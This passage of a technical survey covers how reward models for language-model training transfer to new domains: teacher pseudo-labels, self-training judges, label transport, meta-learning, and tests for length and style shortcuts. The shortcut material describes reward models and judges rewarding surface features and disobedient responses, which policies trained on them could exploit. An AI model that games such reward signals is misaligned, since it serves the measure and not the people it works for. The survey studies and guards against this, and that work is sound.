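The teacher was Llama 3.3 70B, and the models being trained were Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. Besides supervised fine-tuning, which only imitates given responses, the experiments used five preference objectives. DPO, KTO and ORPO train the policy directly on labels. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement-learning algorithms, so they first need a reward model trained on those labels.

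GPT-5 nano compared each generated news summary with the article's reference summary, and the win rate is the share of generated summaries it preferred. Llama's win rate was 83.37% after supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's news summaries, compared with 36.07% after fine-tuning on Reddit summaries. The highest win rate from Reddit data alone was 59.69%, with PPO.

The table also shows how much Llama's summaries varied. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each article and measured how different their embeddings were, where 0 means all 16 were the same.

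| Training method | Win rate, Reddit data | Win rate, pseudo-labeled news | Diversity, Reddit data | Diversity, pseudo-labeled news |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 36.1% | 83.4% | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| DPO | 58.1% | 78.5% | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| KTO | 51.1% | 83.0% | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| ORPO | 35.3% | 82.4% | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| GRPO | 58.8% | 80.2% | 0.35 | 0.25 |

Pseudo-labeling made the summaries much more alike. About 10% of them followed one template, which opens with "The article discusses" and then covers what the author argues and recommends. The teacher used this template at nearly the same rate (10.5%), while human references and Reddit-trained models used it about 0.2% of the time. This suggests that Llama was copying the teacher. Similar summaries of one article aren't necessarily a problem otherwise, since they should all contain the same facts.

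### Why the gain looks like distillation

The training labels and the test reward the same thing. In training, the teacher's text is always labeled as better than the dataset's reference, and in the test, a summary wins by beating such a reference. Karouzos and colleagues checked 200 of their news pairs and found that the judge preferred the teacher's summary in 96.5% of them. A model that imitated the teacher perfectly would therefore score about 96.5%, regardless of what news readers want.

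The pseudo-labeled runs also used no source preferences, so they can't show that source preferences transferred. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't use comparisons, yet it had the highest win rate in the table, and following it with DPO lowered the win rate by five points. Training on a tenth of the pseudo-labeled data was enough to reach a win rate of 83.7%, which makes sense if Llama was mainly learning a style.

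Karouzos and colleagues ran a control in which the teacher summarized Reddit posts instead of news. Fine-tuning on those summaries gave a win rate of only 44.2% on news, and adding DPO raised it to 62.9%. The comparison supports their conclusion that most of the benefit comes from having target-domain data, but the model gained that benefit by imitating the teacher on news articles, which is still distillation.

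Their other runs give better evidence of transfer. Llama scored 57.3% on news after fine-tuning on a mixture of Reddit and news summaries, without a teacher. Applying DPO with human preferences between Reddit summaries then raised the score to 68.5%, a gain of 11 points from source preferences. The gain depends on the starting point, though, because the same preferences added only two points to a model fine-tuned on news summaries alone.

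The safety results need similar care because the two policies compared had different starting points. After GRPO, Llama replied safely to 39.5% of the prompts about violence with a reward model trained on cybercrime preferences, and to 95.6% with one trained on pseudo-labels. But the second policy had first been fine-tuned on the teacher's safe replies, and that step alone brought OLMo to 95.6%. The pseudo-labels also reflect a standard that the researchers wrote into the teacher's prompt, which told it to decline harmful requests and suggest safe alternatives.

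On the cooking forum, a model trained on engineers' preferences won 61.5% of comparisons under a general judge, but 57.6% under a judge that also checked whether the answer suited the forum. With the same change of judge, the pseudo-labeled model's win rate rose from 75.5% to 79.0%. Some answers from the model trained on engineers' preferences treated roasting a turkey as a problem of heat and fat management.

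Pairs like these are risky training data for a reward model. A teacher model wrote all the preferred responses and people wrote all the others, so the reward model could predict every label just by recognizing the teacher's style. Drawing both responses from the same model and having a judge choose between them would be safer.

### A judge that trains on its own labels

In self-training, a reward model labels new pairs and then learns from those labels. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAM-R²*, add written reasons to the labels. (The name refers to *GRAM*, the earlier method of pretraining a judge on unlabeled responses.) Their procedure has five steps:

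1. Train a "preference-proving" model on 40,500 labeled pairs that come with human explanations. Given a pair and its label, this model writes a reason for the label.
2. Have it write reasons for a million pairs that have labels but no explanations, and train a judge to produce both the reason and the label.
3. Let the judge label 750,000 new pairs by majority vote over several runs. Keep the 500,000 most confident labels, and have the proving model write a reason for each.
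4. Retrain the judge on all the data so far, then repeat steps 3 and 4 twice with new pairs.
5. Fine-tune the judge on the human explanations.

The proving model writes four candidate reasons for each pair. To choose one, Wang and colleagues compute

score(z) = −log π(z | pair, label) / log π(z)

where π(z) is the probability the model gives the reason z when it sees no pair. Suppose a specific reason has a log-probability of −20 given the pair and −80 on its own, while a vague one has −15 and −20. The specific reason scores −0.25 and the vague one −0.75, so the specific one wins even though it is less likely given the pair.

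The new pairs came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. An 8-billion-parameter Llama judge reached 85.7% on RM-Bench, a benchmark that covers chat, mathematics, code and safety. A generative judge trained on the same million labels, but without the reasons or the new pairs, reached 79.2%.

The pseudo-labels alone probably explain little of this gain. Self-training on new pairs without reasons gave 80.4% accuracy, only 1.2 points above that judge, compared with 84.1% with the judge's own reasons. The model that wrote the best reasons had learned from human explanations. However, a version trained without the million labeled pairs still reached 82.6%, so those explanations can replace many ordinary labels.

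For a new domain, a developer would replace the Stack Exchange pairs with pairs from that domain. The proving model wouldn't catch the judge's mistakes there, because its task is to justify whatever label it receives, and it can write a persuasive reason for a wrong one.

### Labeling steps from a model's own probabilities

Process reward models need even more labels, since someone has to mark every step of a solution. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, train one without step labels or final answers. They show a general language model a solution with a plus or minus sign after each step, and read off the probability it gives to each sign. The score for the claim that the first error is at step j is

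S(j) = log p⁻(j) + Σ_{t<j} log p⁺(t)

where p⁺(t) and p⁻(t) are the probabilities of a plus and a minus after step t. If no step is wrong, the score is the sum of log p⁺ over all steps.

Suppose a solution has three steps, and the model predicts a plus with probability 0.9 at step 1, 0.4 at step 2 and 0.7 at step 3. The probability that the first error is at step 2 is 0.9 · 0.6 = 0.54. Step 1 gets 0.10, step 3 gets 0.108 and "no error" gets 0.252, so the model's prediction is step 2.

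Judging solutions one at a time like this works poorly, so Gadetsky and colleagues score about 13 together. Each solution appears in the context with a proposed error position, and the language model judges later solutions in light of the earlier ones. They then use reinforcement learning to train a process reward model, built on the same language model, to propose positions that score well together. Once trained, the reward model judges each solution separately.

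On a test of finding the first error in a solution, the F1 score (which combines accuracy on flawed and on correct solutions) rose from 49.8 to 58.3 for grade-school problems and from 26.6 to 39.8 for the hardest competition problems. When the reward model picked the best of eight solutions, accuracy averaged 60.1% over three benchmarks, compared with 60.0% for the same model trained on human step labels. But this second test hardly separates good reward models from mediocre ones, since nine supervised reward models all scored between 60.0% and 60.8%.

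All of these tests were in mathematics, a subject in which the underlying language model performed well. If the model made systematic errors in another subject, the same procedure would turn those errors into labels.

### How a confident judge reinforces its mistakes

Suppose a reward model gives response A a 70% chance of beating response B. Training the model on that 70% as a soft label would change nothing. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference is p − q, where p is the model's probability and q is the label, so here it is zero. If the developer rounds the label up to 100%, training raises p whether or not A is better.

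Training a model on its own rounded labels makes it more confident in its existing predictions for the pairs it labeled. It can still improve on other pairs by extending a mostly correct pattern to them, but it will also extend a pattern that is wrong in the target domain.

Filtering by confidence doesn't solve this. In the following invented example, a judge has learned from a public forum to prefer confident replies, and it now labels 750 pairs of legal answers.

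| Kind of pair | Pairs | Judge's confidence | Correct labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One answer is clearly better | 250 | 97% | 250 |
| A confident answer against a careful, better one | 250 | 95% | 0 |
| The answers are about equally good | 250 | 60% | 150 |

The judge gets 400 of the 750 right, or 53%. Keeping only the 500 labels it is most confident in, the same proportion as in GRAM-R², removes the last row. Accuracy falls to 50%, and every remaining error comes from the judge's preference for confident answers. A majority vote over several runs won't help either, because the judge makes the same mistake each time. Retraining on these labels will strengthen its preference for confident answers.

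Gadetsky and colleagues found that the language model gave very high joint scores when every solution in the batch had the same label, such as "no error" or "wrong from the first step". After a run of identical labels, it gave a high probability to another, whatever the next solution contained. A reward model trained on this score alone could have learned to give the same label regardless of the solution. They added a penalty that applies when more than about three quarters of a batch falls into those two categories.

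They could add this penalty because a judge that marks everything correct is obviously broken. A slight preference for confident legal answers is harder to notice because it looks like ordinary judgment. One way to catch it is to have people label a random sample of the pairs that pass the filter. In the example, 50 such labels would show that about half of the judge's labels are wrong.

### Carrying labels over by matching pairs

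The second way to get labels is to take them from the source data. These methods come from robotics, where people compare two short clips of a robot's movements and a reward model learns from their choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry loss. Each new task normally requires new comparisons. PEARL, which Liu, Du and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids this by matching source clips to target clips and copying the labels across.

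The matching uses optimal transport, the same earth-moving idea as the Wasserstein distance. Here the useful result is the plan, a table T in which T_ij is the amount of earth that goes from source item i to target item j. Two robot tasks may have no common scale on which to measure how far apart i and j are. The Gromov–Wasserstein version therefore compares distances within each task:

minimize Σ (d(i, i′) − d(j, j′))² · T_ij · T_i′j′

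The sum runs over all pairs of source items i, i′ and target items j, j′. Suppose three source items lie at 0, 1 and 5 on a line, and three target items lie at 100, 101 and 105. Matching them in order gives a sum of zero because the distances within each set are the same, even though the two sets are far apart.

Each target pair then gets its pseudo-label from a vote among the source pairs matched to it, with T_ij as the weights. If 80% of the weight comes from source pairs in which the first clip won, the pseudo-label is that the first clip wins.

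PEARL compares raw positions and movements, so it works poorly when the robots differ. *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2026) does the matching in a learned space. It uses 100 human comparisons from each source task (usually three tasks) to train a network that turns each clip into a vector z. It represents a comparison as the difference z_A − z_B, which a second network compresses. Training pushes the compressed representations to be similar across the source tasks while retaining enough information to predict which clip people preferred.

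On the target task, the robot practices and generates new clips, which receive labels through the transport plan. Each label gets a weight:

weight = (share of the winning vote) · exp(−error / average source error)

The error measures how badly the second network reconstructs the comparison after compressing it, and a larger error suggests a less familiar comparison. With an 80% vote and an average error, the weight is 0.8 · e⁻¹ ≈ 0.29. If the error is twice the average, the weight drops to 0.11. These weights multiply the Bradley–Terry loss, so doubtful labels have less influence.

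In simulation, PrefO2O matched or outperformed methods trained on the target task's true rewards. When the source tasks used a different kind of robot, PrefO2O's performance fell by only 5 to 15 percentage points, while the accuracy of PEARL's labels fell sharply. PEARL needs source and target data of the same dimensions, so Wang and colleagues had to pad its inputs with zeros. On a physical robot arm, PrefO2O stacked cubes in 7 of 10 attempts and moved an object into a container in 6 of 10, compared with 2 and 1 for PEARL. Ten attempts per task is very few, but the combined difference, 13 successes out of 20 against 3, is unlikely to be luck.

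Without the pretrained reward model, PrefO2O learned more slowly at first but caught up on several tasks, so the transported labels contribute a good deal by themselves.

### What a language-model version would need

No published work seems to have tested transported labels on language-model preferences. For such a test, a language model can generate two responses to each target prompt, and a reward model's embeddings can provide the difference vectors. But several things that are simple for robots are harder for text.

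One difficulty with text is that which response is better depends on the prompt. A robot in a given domain has one task, so a more direct movement is better in nearly every comparison. With text, each pair has a different prompt, and a shorter response may be better for one prompt and worse for the next. The matching would have to account for the prompt as well as the difference between the responses.

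Label transport has the same problem as embedding matching when the source and target domains contain different mixes of pairs. The transport plan has to match every pair, so some target pairs get their labels from unrelated comparisons. A plan that can leave some pairs unmatched would be safer.

The match can also be reversed. In the example with points on a line, target items at 100, 104 and 105 would fit just as well in reverse order, since the gaps are the same. Something similar can happen with preferences, because swapping the two responses in a pair flips the sign of its difference vector, and flipping all the signs leaves every distance unchanged. If pairs are in random order, a plan that reverses every label can therefore fit about as well as the right one. PrefO2O's second network can break this symmetry by giving the two labels differently shaped clouds of points. Its labels were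 accurate in practice, but its training objective doesn't guarantee that. For text, a few human labels could show which direction is right.

Finally, a developer should compare the transported labels with those the source reward model assigns directly. Both depend on the same source preferences, and if the direct labels are as accurate, the matching adds work without improving accuracy.

### Meta-learning from a few target labels

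A hundred human labels are too few to train a reward model from scratch. Researchers can supplement these labels with other data, as in DIAL's ten-example test, or put labeled examples in the prompt, as *RELIC* does. Meta-learning instead finds starting weights that a few labels can easily improve.

The usual algorithm is model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML). It practices on source domains, treating each in turn as if it were a target with few labels. For domain τ with preference loss L_τ, an inner update takes one small step from the shared weights φ:

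φ_τ = φ − α ∇L_τ(φ)

An outer update then measures the loss of the adapted weights on fresh pairs from the same domain, and changes the starting point to reduce it:

φ ← φ − η · average over τ of ∇L_τ(φ_τ)

When the real target arrives, the developer starts from φ and trains on its few pairs in the ordinary way.

Ordinary joint training optimizes the weights for performance on all the source domains before adaptation, whereas meta-learning optimizes them for performance after it. Take a model with a single weight φ and two source domains with losses ½φ² and 2(φ − 10)². Joint training minimizes the sum of the losses and ends at φ = 8, where they total 40. Meta-learning with an inner step size of 0.2 ends at φ = 2, where they total 130. But after one step of adaptation to each domain, the total is 20.8 from the joint start and only 6.4 from the meta-learned one. The second domain has a steep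 loss, so a single step corrects most of the error there, even when the starting weight is far from that domain's optimum.

*Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (Lin, Son and colleagues, 2026) applies meta-learning to preferences across languages, with one version for reward models and another for policies trained with DPO. With only 100 preference pairs in the target language, meta-learning raised win rates by up to 33.4% over the baselines. The improvement was clearest for a 270-million-parameter Gemma model. For the 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOM, results in European languages were comparable to the baselines or better.

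They also tried larger target samples. The last training step for every policy in the table is DPO on the target pairs, and the columns differ in the steps before it. Each figure is the win rate against the untrained policy, averaged over French, Catalan and Romanian.

| Policy | Target pairs | No other languages | Joint training on other languages | Meta-learning on other languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
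| Gemma 270M | 4,000 | 63.0% | 73.5% | 75.2% |
| Gemma 270M | 40,000 | 64.1% | 72.0% | 79.4% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 8,000 | 61.2% | 61.3% | 65.5% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 40,000 | 66.9% | 71.5% | 69.0% |

With 4,000 pairs, most of Gemma's gain came simply from having data in other languages, and meta-learning improved on joint training by less than two points. For BLOOM, meta-learning beat joint training with 8,000 pairs but did worse with 40,000. The evidence for choosing meta-learning over joint training is therefore mixed once the target has thousands of labels.

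The judge in these experiments was a reward model trained on the full preference dataset, so the win rates measure how well a policy fits that dataset's labels, and speakers of the language might disagree. For rewards that are linear in fixed features, Lin and colleagues also prove a convergence guarantee that limits how far the learned starting point can be from the ideal one. But even the ideal one may suit a particular new language badly.

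The choice of source languages mattered surprisingly little. For French, meta-training on Vietnamese, Indonesian, Arabic and Hindi worked as well as meta-training on Romance languages, within the margin of error.

Meta-learning reduces the number of target labels needed but can require many source labels. In the PrefO2O experiments, a meta-learned reward model for robots did poorly even with 100 human labels from the target task. It had only 100 labels from each of three source tasks, whereas its designers had assumed about 10,000 across ten tasks.

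A well-trained general judge can also serve as a starting point. After fine-tuning on 1,000 labeled pairs about science and engineering, GRAM-R² was 17.1 points more accurate than a judge trained on those pairs alone. The domain wasn't entirely new to GRAM-R², because the pairs came from the same collection of human explanations used to train its preference-proving model. *MemReward* needs a larger sample, with labels for 20% of the data. That greatly reduces the labeling needed for an existing dataset, but a dataset of 10,000 examples would still need 2,000 labels.

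### Good answers instead of comparisons

Sometimes a target domain has good answers but no comparisons between them, like a law firm with a file of finished memoranda. *Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning* (Jia, 2024) presents a form of meta-learning for this case that uses no preference pairs from the target domain.

The inner update trains a policy on a domain's example answers, giving more weight to those with a higher reward:

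L_inner = −exp(r(x, y) / β) · log π(y | x)

The outer update then checks whether this policy gives preferred responses a higher probability than rejected ones, and adjusts the reward model when it doesn't:

L_outer = −log σ(log π(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x))

The outer update needs preference pairs, so it runs only on source domains. In the target domain, the reward model stays fixed and only the policy learns. The reward model has therefore already been trained to do what it will do there, which is to guide a policy that learns from example answers.

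Jia tested the method with an 11-billion-parameter model on 22 held-out domains, of which four were Amazon product categories and 18 were Reddit forums. On the forums, GPT-4 compared each generated answer with the one that readers had preferred. The method's average win rate was 66.9%, compared with 60.3% for PPO with a reward model trained jointly on all the source forums and 55.1% for supervised fine-tuning alone. Both baselines also used example answers from the target, so the gain comes from how the reward model was trained. The policy ranked 75% of held-out forum pairs correctly.

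The example answers are evidence of the target domain's standard. If the memoranda are careful and full of citations, the policy will learn to write that way even if the reward model scores a breezier style higher. If the domain had only unlabeled drafts of mixed quality, they would help much less.

### Each user as a domain

Meta-learning also suits personalization, where every user is a separate domain. Thousands of earlier users supply the source comparisons, and a new user supplies a few. Users differ mostly in which answers they prefer to the same prompt (concept shift), so unlabeled text can't reveal a new user's preferences.

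Personalization does have the advantage of more source domains than a new language or subject. A developer may have preference data in only a handful of languages, but a popular product has many thousands of users. The outer update can learn from them how people's preferences commonly differ, so a few comparisons may be enough to infer a new user's preferences. They won't be enough for someone whose preferences differ in a way that no earlier user's did.

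## Shortcuts and changing standards of judgment

Suppose a reward model trained on a public legal forum agrees with lawyers on 60% of answer pairs. Either of two problems could produce this result. The model may have learned a shortcut, such as scoring length because forum visitors wanted correct answers and those happened to be longer. Or it may have learned what forum visitors want, while lawyers want something else, which is concept shift. Better source data can remove a shortcut, but people who know the target domain have to supply a new standard.

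One way to tell a shortcut from a change in standards is to show forum visitors the pairs that the reward model and the lawyers rank differently. If the visitors agree with the lawyers, the reward model never learned the visitors' own standard. If they prefer the reward model's rankings, the visitors and the lawyers probably have different standards. The developer should explain the relevant law to the visitors first, because people who want a correct answer can still pick a wrong one if they don't know the law.

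### Passing a test for the wrong reason

The broadest test for shortcuts is an early one. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, trained LLaMA models with up to 30 billion parameters to choose which of two responses better follows an instruction. They built 69 distribution shifts, each with a source dataset for training and a target dataset for testing. Six of the eight categories simply make the change large, such as from Python to US history, from easy puzzles to hard ones or from English to Spanish. They measured

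elicitation = S / T

where S is accuracy on the target after source training. T is the best accuracy that any of seven methods reached with up to 650 target examples. Dividing by T avoids blaming the transfer for knowledge that the language model lacks.

After training on Python tasks, the largest model scored 84% on US history, an elicitation of 87%. Random guessing would have an elicitation of about 52%, so this measure isn't comparable to the gap recovered. The model seemed to have learned from programming what it means to follow an instruction.

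The other two categories are probes for particular mistakes. In one, the prompt contains a simple request but also states that the responder would receive $100 for disobeying it. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often scored the disobedient response higher. The table shows how models trained on a single subject did on six probes. The "likelier text" column shows the results of picking the response that is more probable under the original language model, without any preference training.

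| Trained on | Probe | Reward model | Likelier text | Trained on target labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US history | Requests for unhelpful answers | 12.4% | 13.8% | 100.0% |
| Pattern puzzles | Questions that tempt people into logical errors | 13.2% | 36.8% | 100.0% |
| Python | Requests for wrong answers | 42.4% | 18.4% | 95.2% |
| Mathematics | Rewards for disobeying | 45.6% | 48.3% | 91.9% |
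| Python | Common misconceptions | 58.8% | 40.7% | 93.9% |
| Pattern puzzles | Mimicking the user | 94.4% | 51.6% | 96.8% |

The last row is an exception, but most of these models clearly hadn't learned to judge whether a response follows the instruction. The history questions couldn't reveal this because an answer that is wrong or doesn't follow the instruction is usually also improbable text. In both Python and history, a model would therefore mostly choose the same response whether it judged by instruction-following or by resemblance to internet text. A test can distinguish two rules only if it includes pairs on which they disagree, and moving to a distant subject doesn't necessarily supply such pairs.

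Across all the shifts, the 30-billion-parameter reward model agreed with the likelier-text rule on 70% of target examples and with the correct answer on only 66%. The reason is unclear, since the scoring layer starts out random, with no built-in bias toward probable text. If the model had learned the rule as a shortcut, it should have relied on it more after training on sources where the rule works well, but Clymer and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.2). They suggest that features common in pretraining text, such as a helpful persona, may be easier to learn, but their evidence for this is also weak.

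Larger models did better on the large shifts but no better on the probes. Their mistakes also overlapped more with those of the likelier-text rule.

### Reading the answer from inside the model

Clymer and colleagues collected the 15 hardest and most varied shifts into a benchmark and tried to improve on ordinary fine-tuning. The best method, mass mean shift, leaves the language model's weights unchanged. It averages the model's internal activations separately for preferred and rejected responses in the source domain, then subtracts the rejected average from the preferred one to get a direction. For a new pair, it picks the response whose activations lie further along that direction.

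Mass mean shift beat the likelier-text rule by an average of 12% of T, compared with 4% for fine-tuning. A method that matched the target-trained model on every shift would have beaten the rule by 48%. Mass mean shift was close to or below chance on 6 of the 15 shifts.

Its most impressive result is partly an artifact of a weak baseline. In one shift, the preferred response is always the shorter one in training and always the longer one in the test. Mass mean shift beat the likelier-text rule there by 63% of T, while fine-tuning did not beat it. But the likelier-text rule gets nearly every test pair wrong, so random guessing would beat it by 52%, and mass mean shift was at most 11 points better than random guessing.

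For most of the shifts tested, replacing 6 of 650 training examples with target examples completely changed what the model learned. But the length shortcut persisted even when 10% of the examples contradicted it. The model may have memorized those exceptions instead of unlearning the shortcut.

These are 2023 models, and ChatGPT wrote much of the data, so the accuracies are weak evidence about current reward models. The argument about what a successful transfer can prove doesn't depend on which model is used.

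### Testing for length and style

A more direct test changes the suspected shortcut and leaves everything else alone. *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites the preferred response with the same content but neutral formatting, length or tone, and compares

m = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) and m′ = r(x, y′) − r(x, y⁻)

where y′ is the rewritten response. Suppose a bulleted answer scores 2.0, its plain-text version 1.1 and the rejected answer 1.5. The margin falls from 0.5 to −0.4, so removing the bullets reversed the preference. A developer can run a similar test on unlabeled target responses by checking whether a rewrite changes which one ranks higher. It measures only reliance on the feature, and the rewrite has to be harmless. Turning a comparison table into a paragraph may well make an answer worse.

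*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* adds the opposite check, using a small edit that should change the score. It changed the central cultural fact in a response but kept the name of the culture. In other versions, it kept the fact but removed the culture's name, rephrased the sentences or switched the language. The best reward models' scores changed most when the fact changed. Weaker models' scores changed more with the surface edits, so they depended more on wording than on whether the response described the custom correctly.

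Biases differ too much between models and subject areas for one correction to work in every case. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that Gemma and Qwen models used as judges strongly preferred longer responses, while a trained Skywork reward model had almost no length preference. In mathematics, the ordinary reward models in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) scored longer solutions lower.

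Shortcuts often arise when the preferred and rejected responses come from different sources, as with the pseudo-labels from a teacher model. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) found that length alone was enough to identify which model wrote a response for pairs of Qwen models and pairs of Gemma models, but not for OLMo 2.

Test sets can have the same flaw. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a program that searches labeled data for surface features that predict the label. In RewardBench 2's questions about staying on topic, nine of the ten strongest features did not depend on particular words, and were mainly about length and formatting. A reward model that had learned a formatting shortcut could therefore score higher on these questions. The program also tried 95 features on the questions about following precise instructions, and none predicted the label.

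### Remedies and their side effects

Rewritten responses can also serve as training data. If the source pairs include each preferred answer both with and without bullets, bullets predict the label less well and the reward model is less likely to rely on them. Someone has to identify the shortcut and rewrite many answers, however. Drawing responses from more language models takes less work, and it keeps any single model's habits from correlating with the label.

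Other remedies change the training or the finished model. *Factored Causal Representation Learning* splits the embedding into two parts, one meant to carry quality and the other everything else, which made rewards much less sensitive to length. *Beyond Reward Hacking* reports that its penalty on differences between length groups worked better than subtracting points for length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) intervenes after training and targets five features, including exclamation marks and bold type.

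Removing one shortcut can lead the reward model to rely on another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that this happens when several surface features are correlated and each weakly predicts quality. It cites two methods of removing length bias that weakened the link between length and reward. Both also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favored the longer answer.

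Annotators who prefer longer responses may have good reasons. In *DSArena* (2026), people who compared data-science reports written by AI agents chose the one with more pages 68.9% of the time, while language-model judges chose it only 57.6% of the time. Longer reports may contain more analysis, so these figures don't prove that people value length itself. But if a developer removed the effect of length from a reward model for such reports, its scores would probably match readers' preferences less well.

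### When the same answer is right for one audience and wrong for another

*Everyone Deserves a Reward* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset in which only the standard of judgment changes between domains. ChatGPT answered each of 13,000 questions in four roles, as a researcher, a corporate manager, a talk-show host and a poet. In each role's domain, that role's answer counts as better than the other three and a neutral answer. The researcher's answer therefore beats the host's in the academic domain but loses to it in entertainment.

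A reward model that isn't given the domain as input can't match both labels. Of the 16 comparisons for each question, 12 form six contradictory pairs, so the model gets exactly six of those 12 right. It can also get the four comparisons with the neutral answer right, for a maximum of 10 out of 16, or 62.5%. The λ in the earlier bounds is large here, and training on more source data can't reduce it.

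Cheng and colleagues therefore trained a separate reward model for each domain. A LLaMA model trained only on a domain's own pairs averaged 77.9%. Training it first on general preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness raised this to 83.1%, so the general data helped even with domains that contradict each other. However, the labels are artificial because each one depends only on which role ChatGPT was playing. A reward model can predict them by recognizing the poet's vocabulary, without learning what readers of poetry enjoy.

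*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) puts the standard of judgment in the prompt instead. Each of its 1,097 test items has four responses that differ in style, for instance in how formal, technical or concise they are. Language models then wrote a prompt to suit each response. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition, and another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop.

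In this design, a reward model that ignores the stated audience and always ranks the four responses in the same order gets exactly 50% of pairs right and picks the best of four 25% of the time, the same as random guessing. Any accuracy above these levels comes from adapting to the prompt.

Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models. The table shows the two best and how often each gave the same ranking for three phrasings of a prompt.

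| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Best of four | Same ranking for all phrasings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four at once | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |

The best models do adapt, but they still pick the wrong response about half the time when the prompt describes what the user wants. Prompts in a real transfer usually lack that description. Lawyers, for example, rarely say in their questions that they dislike overconfident answers. However, the styles in *RMGAP* are synthetic, and some of the differences between them may be too fine for people to care about.

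### Cultures and professions

*CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested seven general reward models on social situations in which the right behavior depends on an unstated cultural norm. On a benchmark called CultureForest, choosing a response at random scored 56.9. All seven models scored lower, from 54.5 to 56.7, and each did worse when choosing among 16 candidates than among 8, so they slightly tended to prefer responses that the benchmark rates lower. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on cultural preferences scored 60.2.

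On Yuan and colleagues' own benchmark, the general models matched or beat random choice, but the culturally trained model did best. That result is weaker evidence because the same language model labeled the training data and graded the test.

Professional training can reverse readers' preferences. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had people compare literary excerpts by trained writers with excerpts by prompted language models. When judging quality, readers with graduate training in creative writing chose the AI excerpt about 27% of the time, while other college-educated readers chose it about 57% of the time. A reward model that perfectly predicted the majority choice of the other college-educated readers would usually be wrong about what the trained readers preferred.

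In law, the choice of labeler matters too. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) put questions about contracts to eight language models and compared their answers with those of ordinary people and legal professionals. Most of the models answered more like ordinary people. A developer who uses such a model to label legal answers may get labels that reflect the public's standard and mistake it for the lawyers' standard.

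A model can judge poorly in a profession because it lacks knowledge, even when the profession's standard is no different. On the 1,331 Chinese legal pairs in *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the best specially trained reward models scored about 78%, and the best general language model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 86.9%. Giving Claude a reference answer raised its accuracy to 91.8%, and the smaller Qwen3-14B rose from 77.8% to 86.1%. A reference answer mostly supplies facts, so much of the shortfall came from missing knowledge. For drafting legal documents, where no single answer is correct, references helped some models slightly and made others worse.

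Groups can also disagree because one of them judges less carefully. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), crowd workers and experts rated whether summaries were consistent with their source. Agreement between the two groups was −0.35, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while agreement between a Gemma model and the experts was 0.65. The crowd workers didn't distinguish consistency from the other criteria, though they may well want accurate summaries as much as the experts do.

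### How much people share

Most people want answers to be true, clear and safe, so a reward model that learns these qualities in one domain could be useful in all of them. Some of the evidence supports this. In the ten cultures covered by *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness*, leading reward models did consistently well on safety, although easier examples could partly explain this. They did worst on questions about values, and their accuracy there varied most between cultures.

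The literary experiment gives better evidence because people judged the writing. When Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on each author's complete works, both groups preferred the model's excerpts to those of trained writers, with predicted shares of 58% and 70%. The groups agreed about this better prose, though not equally strongly, but disagreed about clichéd prose.

People may also notice the same qualities but weigh them differently. *JudgeProfile* (2026) reports a case in which all seven people agreed that one response was warmer and the other more direct, yet split three to four on which was better. If most disagreements are like this, a reward model could learn to recognize warmth and directness from source data, then learn their relative weight from only a few target labels.

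Preferences also vary within a country or culture. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. In every country, preferences centered on balanced answers, but many people preferred answers that leaned toward traditional or secular values, or toward security or self-expression. A reward model that transfers well to the average Brazilian reader may still work badly for millions of Brazilians.

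It therefore seems reasonable to assume shared standards for safety, factual accuracy and basic writing quality. A developer should expect and look for differences in advice about how to live and in professional judgment about tone or acceptable risk.

### How many labels a check needs

To check a transfer, a developer can collect a random sample of target pairs, have people from the intended audience label them, and keep those labels out of training. For an accuracy p measured on n pairs, the 95% margin of error is about

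1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

At 65% accuracy, the margin of error is about 7 points with 200 labeled pairs and about 3 points with 1,000. So 200 pairs are enough to show that the reward model beats chance, but not to distinguish 65% accuracy from 70%.

Comparing two reward models takes fewer labels if both judge the same pairs, because only the pairs on which they disagree affect the difference in their scores. Suppose they score 65% and 70% on 200 pairs and disagree on 30 of them. The margin of error on the 5-point difference is then about 5 points, compared with about 9 if each model judged a separate sample of 200 pairs.

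Disagreement among annotators also limits the score. If two lawyers agree on 80% of pairs and make independent mistakes, each is right about 89% of the time. Even a perfect reward model would then score only about 89% against one lawyer's labels. A developer should have two people label some of the same pairs to find this limit.

The choice of responses matters as much as their number. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that language models rarely produce the alternatives that people disagree about. Only 15% of sets of four ordinary responses included one that reflected traditional values. Asking a model to write four responses with diverse values raised the share to 60%. If all the responses in a check express similar values, the reward model may agree with people simply because the contested alternatives are missing.

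### Finding rare failures

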